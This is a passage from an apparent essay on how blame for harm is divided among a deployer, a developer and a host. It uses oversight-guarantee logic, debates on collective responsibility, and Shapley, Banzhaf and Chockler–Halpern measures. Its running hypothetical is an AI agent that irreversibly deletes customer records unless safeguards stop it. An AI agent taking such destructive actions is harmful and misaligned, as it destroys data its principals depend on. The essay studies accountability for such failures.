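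Suppose instead that three agents share the work, with the first deciding for factories 1 and 4, the second for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. After three loads, only a lake that already holds two can be in danger. Exactly two of the remaining factories can reach it, and different agents decide for them. Either agent can save the fish by using another lake, so both are responsible if the fish die. Two agents are enough to ensure that someone is responsible if the fish die, with one deciding for factories 1 to 3 and the other for 4 to 6.

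Mohsen and Naumov prove that this holds generally. If reassigning control over the decisions can achieve *k*-oversight, then *k* parties are enough. Their method gives each point in the process a number, roughly how many avoidable wrong turns separate it from harm. The number is zero where harm is certain. No single decision lowers it by more than one, and there is always an option that doesn't lower it. If the process starts at *k*, one party can control all the points numbered *k*, another those numbered *k* − 1, and so on down to 1. Each party can then prevent the harm alone by never choosing an option that lowers the number.

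In the records example, a single party can be responsible for the loss, whatever order the parties act in, because P's failure to assign an overseer is enough to lose the records. No reassignment can therefore make two parties responsible for every loss. The company would have to change the safeguards themselves. For example, the host could refuse permanent deletions for a month and check for complaints, so that the records would survive even without an overseer.

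The method may be hard to apply to separate companies because it can assign the same decision to different parties depending on what happened earlier, and it assumes that any party can take over any decision. It also counts parties without accounting for whether they are likely to fail together. Two agents running on the same model count as two, even if the same misleading input would cause both to fail.

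Two-oversight guarantees diffusion, which Jiang and Naumov regard as a defect because people who share responsibility may each leave the work to someone else, whereas Mohsen and Naumov want two-oversight because it provides a second chance to stop the harm. The mathematics can't show which effect is stronger, because that depends on how people and AI agents behave. Software that always carries out its assigned check is presumably less likely than a busy employee to leave the work to others.

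### Checking large systems

Mohsen and Naumov's method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input is a game tree that maps the whole decision process, and such trees quickly become enormous. A logical formula can often describe the same process in far less space. The formula for the records example is "P and (D or H)".

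Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to check a process described by a formula, when each party acts once and sees all the earlier choices. To show that there are no voids, we have to establish that

In every course of events that ends in harm, at least one party could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm, whatever the later parties did.

This problem is difficult because it switches between "every" and "some". It is Π₃-complete, where the 3 counts the alternating layers. An NP problem, which is already hard in general, has a single layer because solving it means determining whether *some* solution exists. Checking that there is never any diffusion is Π₂-complete, with two layers. Checking that there are neither voids nor diffusion is also Π₂-complete, which is surprising because it combines both tasks. For higher-order responsibility, checking that somebody is always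 responsible at order *d* or lower is Π-complete at level 2*d* + 1, so each further order adds two layers.

These results concern the hardest cases. They imply that we shouldn't expect a fast way to check for voids that works for every arrangement of developers, deployers, hosts and agents. A particular arrangement may still be easy to check, especially if, as in the records example, each party has one precaution to take and no precaution ever does damage. This is because the worst that later parties can do is then always to do nothing.

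For each party in such a system, an investigator looking into one past incident need only check whether the harm would have been avoided if that party had taken its precaution, the earlier parties had done what they actually did, and the later parties had done nothing. Suppose the parties acted in the order D, P, H, and D built the prompt but P assigned no overseer. With D's prompt in place, an overseer would have saved the records even if H had kept no backup, so P is responsible. Even for a thousand parties, a computer could do these checks almost at once. The method fails if safeguards can interfere with one another, as with the two data formats, because a later party may then do more harm by acting than by doing nothing.

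## Whether people who never organised can be blamed as a group

P and D could have saved the customer records together, but the members of a preventing coalition may be strangers, rivals, or people who would have refused to help whatever the others did. The formal test shows only that they had a joint strategy, and blaming them for not using it seems to require more than that.

### Passengers on a train

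Virginia Held raised this question in 1970 in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals be Morally Responsible?* Her example is a few strangers in a subway car who see one person beating another and do nothing. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, makes the attacker too strong for any one passenger to stop, but not for two acting together. The passengers then have the same kind of joint power as P and D.

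As Schmid reports, Held thinks the passengers can be responsible as a collection for failing to act as a group. Every passenger is then responsible too, though perhaps to very different degrees. In some cases she makes only the weaker claim that each passenger is responsible for not trying to organise the others. Held also thinks people are responsible only if they are aware of what they are doing, so someone who rings a doorbell without knowing that it will set off a bomb is not responsible for the deaths.

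Schmid doubts that the collection's responsibility passes to every passenger, because it is hard to say what each would be responsible for. None of them could have overpowered the attacker alone, and morality doesn't require anyone to risk serious injury by trying. Each could have tried to organise the others, but failing to do that is different from failing to help the victim.

Suppose that one passenger calls the police and asks the others to help, but the others all look away. The passengers still failed to act as a group, and that group includes the one who asked, but that passenger isn't to blame at all. D is in the same position when it builds the prompt and P assigns nobody.

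Schmid blames the passengers together without automatically blaming each of them, but only if they were jointly aware of what they ought to do. A passenger who has seen the attack but thinks that another hasn't must first get the other's attention. If both know that they should step in and one refuses, they have failed together, but the one who refused is personally to blame. This rightly avoids personally blaming the helpful passenger. It is less clear what blaming the group adds if the blame ends up with the people who refused.

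Blaming the group might add something to blaming its members in a case from Sara Rachel Chant, whose argument Schmid discusses. Three gunmen are in a standoff, each aiming at another, while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up the last sip from his flask, but if any of them lowers his gun, somebody may get shot. Chant concludes that the three are responsible as a collection although none is responsible individually. Schmid replies that we still need to explain what makes the failure theirs, and suggests that it is theirs because they chose to threaten one another instead of helping.

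### Two doctors who went golfing

Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, describes a patient who will die painlessly unless surgeons operate. Dr Slice would have to make the incision and Dr Patch stitch it up. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors go golfing, and the patient dies. Neither would have stayed even if the other had.

Slice was right not to cut because Patch wasn't going to stitch, and Patch had no wound to stitch because Slice hadn't cut. Each may have had a duty to act if the other did, but neither broke that duty, because the other didn't act. Estlund points out that three plausible claims can't all be true: that leaving the patient to die was wrong, that nothing is wrong unless some agent had an obligation to act differently, and that neither doctor had such an obligation.

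The formal tests don't solve this puzzle. The doctors are a minimal preventing coalition, and each also saw to the death, since either doctor's omission made it certain. But Slice's only alternative was to make an incision that would have made the death worse.

One reply is that the doctors were not really able to save the patient. Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, discusses Zofia Stemplowska's comparison with two strangers in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save someone's life only if both press the same number, and they can't communicate. Estlund agrees with Stemplowska that the strangers are unable to save the person, but he argues that the doctors are different because each knows exactly what to do and how to do it.

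The button case also shows a weakness in the formal tests. The strangers have a joint strategy that works, such as both pressing 7, so they count as a preventing coalition. They even pass the strictest knowledge test, because each knows that this strategy would work. But 999 other strategies would work equally well, and the strangers have no way to agree on one. Estlund suspects that in practice both would press 1, because it stands out.

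Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, accept that the doctors could have saved the patient, and argue that the two of them together ought to have operated, although neither ought to have started alone. The reverse can also happen. Amy and Brad have a grandmother who enjoys a visit from one relative but becomes distressed if two come, and each knows that the other isn't going. Amy ought to visit, and so ought Brad, but it is false that the two of them together ought to visit. What several people together ought to do depends on which of their joint options is best, and that option need not combine the best option for each person.

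On this view, an obligation can belong to two people together without belonging to either one or to an organisation they form. Estlund's similar idea is a "plural requirement", which applies to a set of agents but not to the individual agents. Both ideas explain why something went wrong when the patient died, but not who is to blame.

We could also blame each doctor for being unwilling. Patch's refusal gave Slice a good reason not to cut, but it doesn't excuse Slice's unwillingness, because Slice would have gone golfing even if Patch had been ready to stitch. A change of heart by Slice alone would have made no difference to the patient, so Slice's attitude wasn't a but-for cause of the death, but that doesn't make the attitude acceptable.

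P and D have a weaker excuse than the doctors. At worst, D wastes $5,000 building a prompt that nobody answers, whereas Slice makes the patient's death agonising by cutting when Patch won't stitch. Building the prompt may also encourage P to act, since P could then save the records alone.

### Duties to organise

In *Group Duties*, Collins (2019) holds that only some groups can have duties of their own. A "collective", such as a state or a company, has a procedure for making decisions as a group. Members of a "coalition" have no such procedure, but they share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. This sense of "coalition" is narrower than the one in game theory. Any other group is a "combination", as P and D would be if they were strangers.

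According to Collins, only collectives can have duties as groups. If someone says that a combination ought to do something, the most charitable interpretation is that each member has a duty to respond to the others with that result in view. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, an earlier article by Collins, argues that individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming a collective, which then has the duty to act.

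Collins explains in *Abilities and Obligations* why an unorganised group can have the power to do something without having a duty to do it. A mob with no leader can storm a building that none of its members could storm alone, so unorganised groups have abilities. But an obligation is supposed to guide a decision, and an unorganised group can't make decisions.

Collins argues that even conditional commitments aren't enough for a joint decision. A driver who decides to turn left if the car ahead does hasn't made a joint decision with that car's driver. By the same reasoning, P and D would not become a single decision-maker just because each was prepared to act if the other did. However, Collins defends the paper's conclusion only for very large groups, such as humanity or all carbon emitters, so the argument fits a whole industry better than two companies.

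In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson (2020) disputes Collins's defence of the claim that a group needs a decision procedure to have duties. According to Mellor and Shea, Anne Schwenkenbecher holds that some obligations belong to several people together, but denies that these can diverge from the individuals' obligations.

Collins's approach gives a fairly good answer to the puzzle about the doctors. Each should have been ready to operate with the other and should have said so, but neither was ready. On this view, each doctor failed individually, even though neither seemed to have. An investigator can also check for this kind of failure, for example by finding out whether P ever asked D what the agent did before deleting data.

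Schmid's objection to Held still applies, though, because failing to make a phone call seems a much smaller wrong than letting someone die. How serious it is not to call must depend partly on what the call could have achieved. Collins also warns against assuming that duty and blame always go together, since a duty helps someone decide what to do and blame is a judgement about what they did. An investigator who shows that P and D each had a duty to talk has therefore not shown how much either is to blame for the lost records.

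### Good intentions and bad results

The doctors didn't care enough about their patient, but people who do care can also fail together. Basu (2020), in *The Samaritan's Curse*, describes a game in which two rich players each choose A, B or C, and their choices also determine the income of a poor bystander. If they make the same choice, the payments are:

| Both players choose | Each player receives | The bystander receives |
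|---|---|---|
| A | $102 | $20 |
| B | $104 | $6 |
| C | $106 | $4 |

If both players are selfish, they both choose B, the game's only *Nash equilibrium* (a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own). Then a good Samaritan persuades each of them to value the bystander's income as much as their own. A player who switches from B to C while the other stays at B loses $2, and the bystander gains $4, so switching now seems right. But if both switch, the bystander gets only $4, less than when both chose B.

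The players won't stay at A either, because a player who switches to B gains $18 while the bystander loses only $16. Basu counts an outcome as good if the bystander gets more than $15, which happens only when both players choose A, so neither can bring it about alone. He concludes that nobody is morally responsible for the bad outcome, and compares some harms of this kind to earthquakes. He thinks calling the pair responsible would achieve little if we couldn't divide that responsibility between them.

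The example depends on an odd kind of morality, because the players care about the bystander but not about each other. Each ignores the $22 that switching from A to B costs the other. Basu accepts that if both players wanted the highest total income for everyone, the best outcome would always be an equilibrium. They might still fail to reach it if there were several equilibria and a worse one stood out.

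Another of Basu's examples is closer to the records example. A hundred villagers throw their garbage into two ponds, and all the fish in a pond die if two or more people use it. At first half the villagers use each pond, so there are no fish, and nobody can save any by switching. A law against using one pond lets fish live there. Basu argues that using that pond may then become immoral, although before the law it was no worse than using the other, and he calls this "conferred morality". A published standard under which deployers assign overseers and developers build confirmation prompts could have the same effect on P and D.

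Basu also observes that real players could propose an agreement to choose A. The game doesn't include that move, so anyone who blames the players for not making a proposal is assuming a larger game. Similarly, a model in which companies P and D can each only take or skip their own precaution leaves out the possibility that one of them could have written to the other.

*The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (Duijf, 2022) distinguishes harms that a group merely causes from harms that it causes knowingly or intentionally. If the members intended the harm together, each took part intentionally and is to blame as an accomplice, even if withdrawing would have changed nothing. If the group merely caused the harm, there may be a responsibility void, in which the group is to blame but no member is. Duijf also identifies conditions under which no such void can arise, because the group can fail in its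 obligation only if at least one member fails in theirs.

If P and D had agreed to leave out the safeguards and accepted that the records would be lost, their intention would matter. Both would be accomplices, and neither could escape blame by pointing out that the other's omission was enough to cause the loss. An agreement made only to save money would be less serious, though they might still have known the risk. If each skipped its precaution without knowing about the other, they caused the loss together only in the weakest sense.

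### The deployer and the developer under three sets of facts

Suppose again that P, D and H all did nothing. In the first version, P had promised in a contract to assign an overseer and D had promised to build the prompt. In the second, they had no contract, but they knew each other and had weeks to discuss safeguards before P switched the agent on. In the third, P bought the agent through a reseller, and neither company knew that the other existed. The positions lead to roughly these conclusions about who is to blame:

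| Position | They had a contract | They could have talked | They did not know of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | the pair and each member | each member, at least for not organising | nobody |
| Schmid | the pair, and each member who refused | the pair, if they were jointly aware of the danger | nobody |
| Collins | each member, and the pair if it could make decisions | each member, for not coordinating | nobody |
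| Basu | each member, if the contract created a moral duty | nobody, unless talking was a move in the game | nobody |

A contract that only lists each company's tasks doesn't make the companies a collective in Collins's sense. A joint safety committee might, because Collins's standard is low enough that three friends agreeing on where to have lunch can count. The contract does weaken P's excuse that an overseer would have been useless without a prompt. P had promised to assign an overseer, and D's failure didn't cancel that promise unless the contract made it conditional on the prompt. This doesn't settle whether a court would hold the two companies jointly liable.

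Mellor and Shea are missing from the table because their account concerns what people ought to do. Their rough test for a joint option is that the parties would succeed if each intended to do its part, and that each can intend this. P and D pass the test in all three versions, even when neither has heard of the other. So it could be true that they ought to have acted together even if it would be unfair to blame either of them.

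The parties in the third version are less innocent if D knew that somebody would deploy its agent. Without knowing each other's names, D could have built the prompt for every customer and explained in the manual that a person had to answer it, and P could have read the manual.

### From joint power to joint blame

These cases suggest that parties who together could have prevented a harm can be blamed jointly only if they knew about the danger and had a fair chance to act together. That chance usually requires a way to communicate, unless a single plan is obvious, as it was to the doctors, who each knew their part.

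They also need enough time to organise. Passengers who see an attack may have only a minute, and an AI agent can delete a database before anyone can pick up a phone. But P and D could have taken their precautions in the weeks before P switched the agent on, so the speed of the deletion doesn't excuse them.

The strangers with the buttons lacked a salient plan, meaning one that stands out to everyone involved. P and D had one, since each had only one precaution to take. With H included, the plan is less clear, because D might leave the job to H while H leaves it to D. A plan that names who does each task would avoid this.

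Finally, each party needs reasonable assurance that the others will act. How much is reasonable depends on what would happen if that party acted alone. Before making an incision, Slice should be nearly certain that Patch will stitch it, while D needs much less assurance before spending $5,000 on a prompt.

A party also can't fairly complain about a lack of assurance if it helped create the doubt. Patch may have been unreliable, but Slice never offered to operate and would have refused an invitation. If D had offered to build the prompt and P had turned it down, only D would have a good excuse. When all these conditions are met, it seems fair to blame P and D for losing the records and not merely for failing to talk, with an exception for any member that did its part or seriously offered to.

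Leading AI developers came closer to meeting these conditions in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). These statements make it harder for any of the companies to claim that it didn't see the danger or had nobody to talk to. Each can still say that slowing down alone would only let its rivals overtake it, but that doesn't excuse refusing to negotiate. The companies may still lack the joint power to prevent a particular harm, since developers outside an agreement could carry on. They also haven't settled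 on a plan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that the measure OpenAI had suggested was easy to game. Competition law may be another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit production or development. If it forbids a joint slowdown, the companies have a reason not to make a private pact, but they can still ask for an exemption or support legislation that applies to all of them, as Amodei did in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

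## Dividing a group's responsibility among its members

Even if it is fair to blame P and D together for the loss of the records, a regulator that fines them has to decide how much each should pay. P belongs to both minimal preventing coalitions, {P, D} and {P, H}, while D and H belong to one each, but this does not determine how to divide the fine. The usual way to calculate shares from such a list is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

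### Averaging over the orders of joining

The calculation starts by scoring every coalition. Yazdanpanah and colleagues score a coalition 1 if it contains a minimal responsible coalition and 0 otherwise, and Baier and colleagues use the same rule. In the records example, {P, D}, {P, H} and {P, D, H} score 1, and all others score 0.

The parties can join a group one at a time, in any order. In each order, the party whose joining first makes the group able to save the records gets the credit. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

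| Order of joining | Party that completes a preventing coalition |
|---|---|
| P, D, H | D |
| P, H, D | H |
| D, P, H | P |
| D, H, P | P |
| H, P, D | P |
| H, D, P | P |

P therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and D and H get 1/6 each. These orders serve only to calculate the average and do not represent who acted first.

For *n* parties, the general formula for the share of party *i* is

> sum, over every coalition S without *i*, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

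Here v is the score, |S| is the number of members in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before *i*. The second bracket is 1 if *i* makes the difference and 0 if not. D makes the difference only when S is {P}, so its share is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

We get the same shares if we score coalitions by their power to guarantee the loss. P can guarantee it alone, and D and H can guarantee it together.

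P's share is four times D's because D and H can replace each other and nobody can replace P. Without H, P and D would have 1/2 each. If ten parties could each have supplied a safeguard for P's overseer to use, P would have 10/11 and each of the ten would have 1/110. A developer that left out its safeguard would then bear less than 1% of the responsibility, because nine others had left theirs out too.

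### Two other measures

The Banzhaf index counts coalitions instead of orders. P makes the difference to three of the four coalitions the other parties can form: {D}, {H} and {D, H}. D and H each make the difference to one of their four. The raw values of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to more than 1. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the index can over-blame people in this way. Dividing each value by the total gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. P's share is slightly larger under the Shapley value, which counts {D, H} twice as much as {D} or {H}, while the Banzhaf index counts all three equally.

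Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures each party's responsibility separately instead of dividing a total among them. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the outcome depend on that party. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a degree of 1.

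When nobody acts in the records example, P's choice would have mattered if D had built the prompt, and D's or H's would have mattered if P had assigned an overseer. Each party's choice needed only one other change to matter, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

| Measure | P | D | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index, normalised | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
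| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The Chockler–Halpern degree does not depend on how many ways a party could have made a difference. P could have prevented the harm with either D or H, and D only with P, but P and D get the same degree. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) object in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that this can give a component that matters to one small set of others a higher degree than a component that matters to hundreds of slightly larger sets.

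That insensitivity to numbers has an advantage, though. With ten interchangeable safeguards, D's degree would still be 1/2, because D needed only P to change. A degree of 1/2 seems to describe D's conduct better than 1/110 does, but it is useless for dividing costs.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it believed or ought to have believed. In the firing squad example, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

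### The poisoned wine

Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate the Shapley method with four community leaders, N, E, W and S, who visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison and E has one with 3 grams. W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Four grams of either substance will kill, but each gram of one cancels a gram of the other. N and E have access to the king's wine before W and S do, and no leader sees what the others put in. All four drop in their pills, the poison cancels half of the antidote, and the remaining 4 grams of antidote kill the king.

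No leader could have made sure alone that the king would live. Four minimal groups could have:

| Group | A plan that keeps the king alive |
|---|---|
| N and S | both keep their pills |
| E and S | both keep their pills |
| W and S | W drops the pill in, S keeps it |
| N, E and W | E drops the pill in, N and W keep theirs |

Each plan leaves at most 3 grams of either substance in the cup, whatever the others do. S belongs to three of the four groups and gets a share of 1/2, while N, E and W get 1/6 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues think this is right because a leader with more power should have more responsibility.

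However, the shares leave out important facts about the death. If W alone had kept the pill, only 1 gram of antidote would have been left over and the king would have lived. If N alone had kept it, 5 grams would have been left over and he would still have died. N's poison made the final mixture less deadly. N and W still get the same share, because a share measures what each could have contributed to a safe plan, not how each one's conduct affected the result.

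Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that when the law attaches a sanction to an outcome, the members of a responsible group could split the sanction in these proportions. If the fine for losing the records were $60,000, P would pay $40,000, and D and H would pay $10,000 each. The advantages are that the rule is public and the payments cover the whole fine. But if all three parties choose at the same time, D owes $10,000 even if it built the prompt, because building it doesn't change what D had the power to do. If D builds the prompt before P chooses, P could have saved the records alone, so P owes the full $60,000 and D owes nothing. D took the same precaution in both cases, so its share of the fine shouldn't depend on the timing.

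Splitting a fine also treats the shares as real proportions. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* cautions that the particular numbers may have no meaning of their own, though they can rank causes by importance. A ranking might help an investigator decide whom to interview first, but it doesn't justify charging P exactly four times as much as D.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also make a mistake about combined harms. They state that a party's responsibility for "a murder or a robbery" is the sum of its responsibilities for the two crimes. But everyone's shares must add up to 1 for any outcome, including a combined one, and these sums would add up to 2. If the agent leaked some records and deleted others, a regulator would have to calculate the shares for each harm separately.

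### Adding risk, cost and conduct

A score of 1 or 0 treats a reliable, low-cost plan the same as a high-cost one. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* uses a graded score instead. A group's blame is how much it could have reduced the probability of the harm, multiplied by a factor that falls as the cost rises. The cost includes the effort of getting the members to cooperate, so a group of strangers with no common language gets a score near zero. The Shapley formula then divides the full group's blame among its members.

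The paper first applies this to 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each is individually hardly to blame, since holding back would almost certainly not save the fish. But if they could easily have agreed on a system of fines, the group is very much to blame, and the formula assigns some of that blame to each fisherman.

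In a second example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill, and five members vote no. One of them believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that *n* members applying pressure together could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points, at a cost of 100*n*. Her blame changes with the details:

| The member's situation | Blame of the whole committee | Her own blame |
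|---|---|---|
| She voted no, and switching would have cost her 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching would have cost her only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Switching would have cost 2,000, but pressure works less well (3*n* points) | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| As in the first row, but she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The committee is less to blame in the third row than in the first, but she is slightly more to blame, because her own vote matters more when persuasion is weak. In the last row she is still partly to blame even though she voted yes, because she could have put pressure on the others. Similarly, a developer that builds a prompt is still partly to blame if it never tells the deployer that somebody has to answer it.

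This method can give D and H different shares. Suppose, as before, that the risk of losing the records is 40% without safeguards, that P and D could cut it to 2% for $35,000, and that P and H could cut it to 6% for $50,000. Suppose also that coordination is free and that a cost of $100,000 would excuse a group entirely. {P, D} then scores 0.38 × 0.65 = 0.247, and {P, H} scores 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.170. The full group also scores 0.247, since it can't do better than P and D's plan. The formula gives P 0.152, D 0.067 and H 0.028. D's share is more than twice H's because its precaution is cheaper and works better. But these figures depend on the $100,000 cutoff, which somebody has to choose.

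*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) scores a coalition by how likely the harm would be if its members acted as they actually did and everyone else did their best to prevent it.

The paper's example is two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They will crash if neither stops. If they brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so the risk of a crash is 12% even if both brake. In the example, neither brakes. If only the second car had braked, the risk would have been 60%, and if only the first had braked, it would have been 20%. The first car's failure to brake therefore raises the risk from 12% to 60% if we count it before the second car's failure, and from 20% to 100% if we count it after. The average increase, 0.64, is the first car's share of the responsibility.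 The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because neither could have avoided that risk. If both cars brake and still crash, both get zero.

The first car gets the larger share of responsibility because its brakes would have worked better. This is reasonable for judging a single crash. As a general rule, however, it means that a company with better safety equipment bears more responsibility if it fails to use that equipment, which might discourage some companies from buying it.

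Applied to the records example, the method no longer charges D for a loss that followed after it did its part:

| Who took a precaution | Shares from power alone | Shares from the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | P 2/3, D 1/6, H 1/6 | P 2/3, D 1/6, H 1/6 |
| D only | P 2/3, D 1/6, H 1/6 | P 1 |
| P only | P 2/3, D 1/6, H 1/6 | D 1/2, H 1/2 |

Contrary to one of the paper's general claims, a party's share can fall when we describe an avoidable outcome more broadly. When nobody acts, P's share of responsibility for "P assigned no overseer" is 1. That outcome always leads to the loss of the records, so "the records were lost" is a broader description, but P's share of responsibility for it is 2/3. An investigator can therefore change the shares by rewording the harm.

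### Whether rules for sharing gains suit blame

The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other method satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* uses a version of this result that H. P. Young proved in 1985, which has three conditions. *Efficiency* requires that the members' shares add up to the group's total. *Symmetry* requires that renaming the parties makes no difference. *Strong Monotonicity* requires that if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation as in the second.

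Efficiency makes sense for dividing a profit, since money one partner takes is no longer there for the others. Blame isn't scarce in that way. Two assassins who shoot the same victim get 1/2 each, but the presence of the second doesn't halve the first one's guilt. The philosopher David Cooper goes further and argues that some collective responsibility doesn't divide at all, just as nobody can credit each ingredient of a stew with a fixed part of the flavour. Efficiency is easier to defend for a sum of money, such as the cost of restoring the records.

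The other two conditions make blame depend only on power. D and H get equal shares even if D had promised a prompt in its contract and H had promised nothing. D's share is also the same whether it left out the prompt by mistake or to save money. The paper acknowledges that its definitions leave out how far someone departed from a legal norm. This is one reason not to confuse these shares with the percentages of fault that juries set.

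Triantafyllou and colleagues add a condition, *performance monotonicity*, that matters for blame but not for profit. It requires that, if the others' conduct stays the same, a party doesn't get more blame for choosing something that leads to a better result. They prove that no method can satisfy this condition together with Efficiency, Symmetry and the rule that a party who never makes a difference gets no blame.

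A two-party case shows how the Shapley value violates the condition. Suppose P has one employee, who can either oversee the agent or copy some records by hand. Overseeing saves all the records if D has built a prompt and none otherwise. Copying saves 10% of them either way. D builds no prompt.

| P's choice | Records saved | P's blame | D's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| oversee | 0% | 5 | 95 |
| copy | 10% | 45 | 45 |

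Blame is measured in percentage points of records that P and D together could have saved but didn't. If P has its employee oversee the agent, P has done its part in the best joint plan, and nearly all the blame goes to D. If P has the employee copy records instead, P saves more records but gets nine times as much blame, because a prompt from D would no longer have helped.

This isn't always unfair. If P had no idea what D would do, the Shapley value rewards it for keeping to the plan that could have prevented the harm. But if P knew there was no prompt, copying was the sensible choice, and a rule that punishes it gives companies a reason to carry out their part of a plan that has already failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf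 index, having an accurate model of its partner did not minimize the overriding agent's blame.

They propose a method called *average participation*, which takes the improvement each coalition could have made, divides it equally among the members who matter, and averages over all the coalitions. It satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. In the copying example, P's blame falls from 20 to 15 when it copies. However, the method leaves much of the blame unassigned. When all three parties do nothing in the records example, P gets about 19%, D and H get about 12% each, and 57% goes to nobody. That may be acceptable in a report on what went wrong, but it would leave part of the cost of the lost records uncovered.

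Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider an investigator who doesn't know everything each party did. They propose that this uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame, so each party gets the smallest share consistent with the evidence. Suppose P and H did nothing, and the logs don't show whether D built the prompt. If D built it, P gets all the blame. If D didn't, P's share is 2/3, and D and H get 1/6 each. Under the rule, P gets 2/3, D and H get nothing, and 1/3 is left unassigned. H gets no blame because of the uncertainty about D, even though H is known to have kept no backup.

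### One company or several departments

All of these calculations require a list of parties, and an organisation can appear on it as one party or several. Suppose H has a storage unit and a scheduling unit, and a backup exists only if both do their jobs. The minimal preventing coalitions are now {P, D} and {P, storage, scheduling}. The Shapley shares change, even though the three companies can take the same precautions as before. The shares change again if either unit could have kept a sufficient backup alone.

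| How the model treats H | P | D | H in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one party | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| two units, both needed | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| two units, either enough | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

H's total happens to be the same in the last two rows, but D's share is three times as large when both units have to cooperate as when either will do, although nothing about D has changed. Needing both units makes H's backup harder to arrange, so D is more important as P's partner than when it is only one of three possible partners.

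Companies would have reasons to argue about how the parties are counted. If P counts as two departments that must both act before there is an overseer, its total rises from 2/3 to 5/6, so P would rather appear as one party. If D and H belong to the same group and count as one, their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Adding the AI agent to the list would change the figures again. Baier and colleagues say they don't intend their values to be compared across models, but a fine has to rest on one model, and each party will propose the one that suits it.

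A regulator could reduce the problem by dividing responsibility among the companies first, then dividing H's sixth between its two units. H's internal organisation would then have no effect on what D owes. This method treats H as able to act as a single body, which is fair if its managers could have told both units to keep a backup. It is less fair if "H" is two separate firms that sell a joint service and neither can give the other orders.

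## Counting an AI agent as one of the parties

So far the agent in the records example has not been a party. It deletes the records unless somebody's safeguards stop it. An investigator could instead treat the deletion as a choice, and assume that the records would have survived without any safeguards if the agent had refrained. That choice could belong to the agent, to D as its developer, or to P as its deployer.

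The table gives the minimal preventing coalitions and Shapley shares for each treatment. In every row, P, D and H took no precautions, and the agent deleted the records.

| Whose choice the deletion was | Minimal preventing coalitions | Agent | P | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's (fixed behaviour) | {P, D}, {P, H} | not a party | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| the agent's | {agent}, {P, D}, {P, H} | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
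| D's | {D}, {P, H} | not a party | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| P's | {P} | not a party | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's 7/12 comes from getting the credit in 14 of the 24 orders in which the four parties can join. The agent can prevent the loss alone, so it gets the credit unless P and at least one of D and H have already joined. This gives it the credit in all 12 orders where it joins first or second, and in the two where it joins third, after D and H.

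P's share ranges from 1/6 to 1. If the fine were $60,000, P would owe from $10,000 to the full amount, depending on a decision about the model and not on anything P did.

The results of other tests change too. If the agent is a party, P no longer saw to the loss, because P's failure to assign an overseer didn't guarantee it when the agent could still have refrained. Karimian and colleagues' combined test, which identified nobody in the main case, would now identify the agent.

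### Whether the agent makes choices

The formal definitions don't determine which row to use. They require only that a party in a game have a list of possible actions, so even a valve that can be open or shut would qualify.

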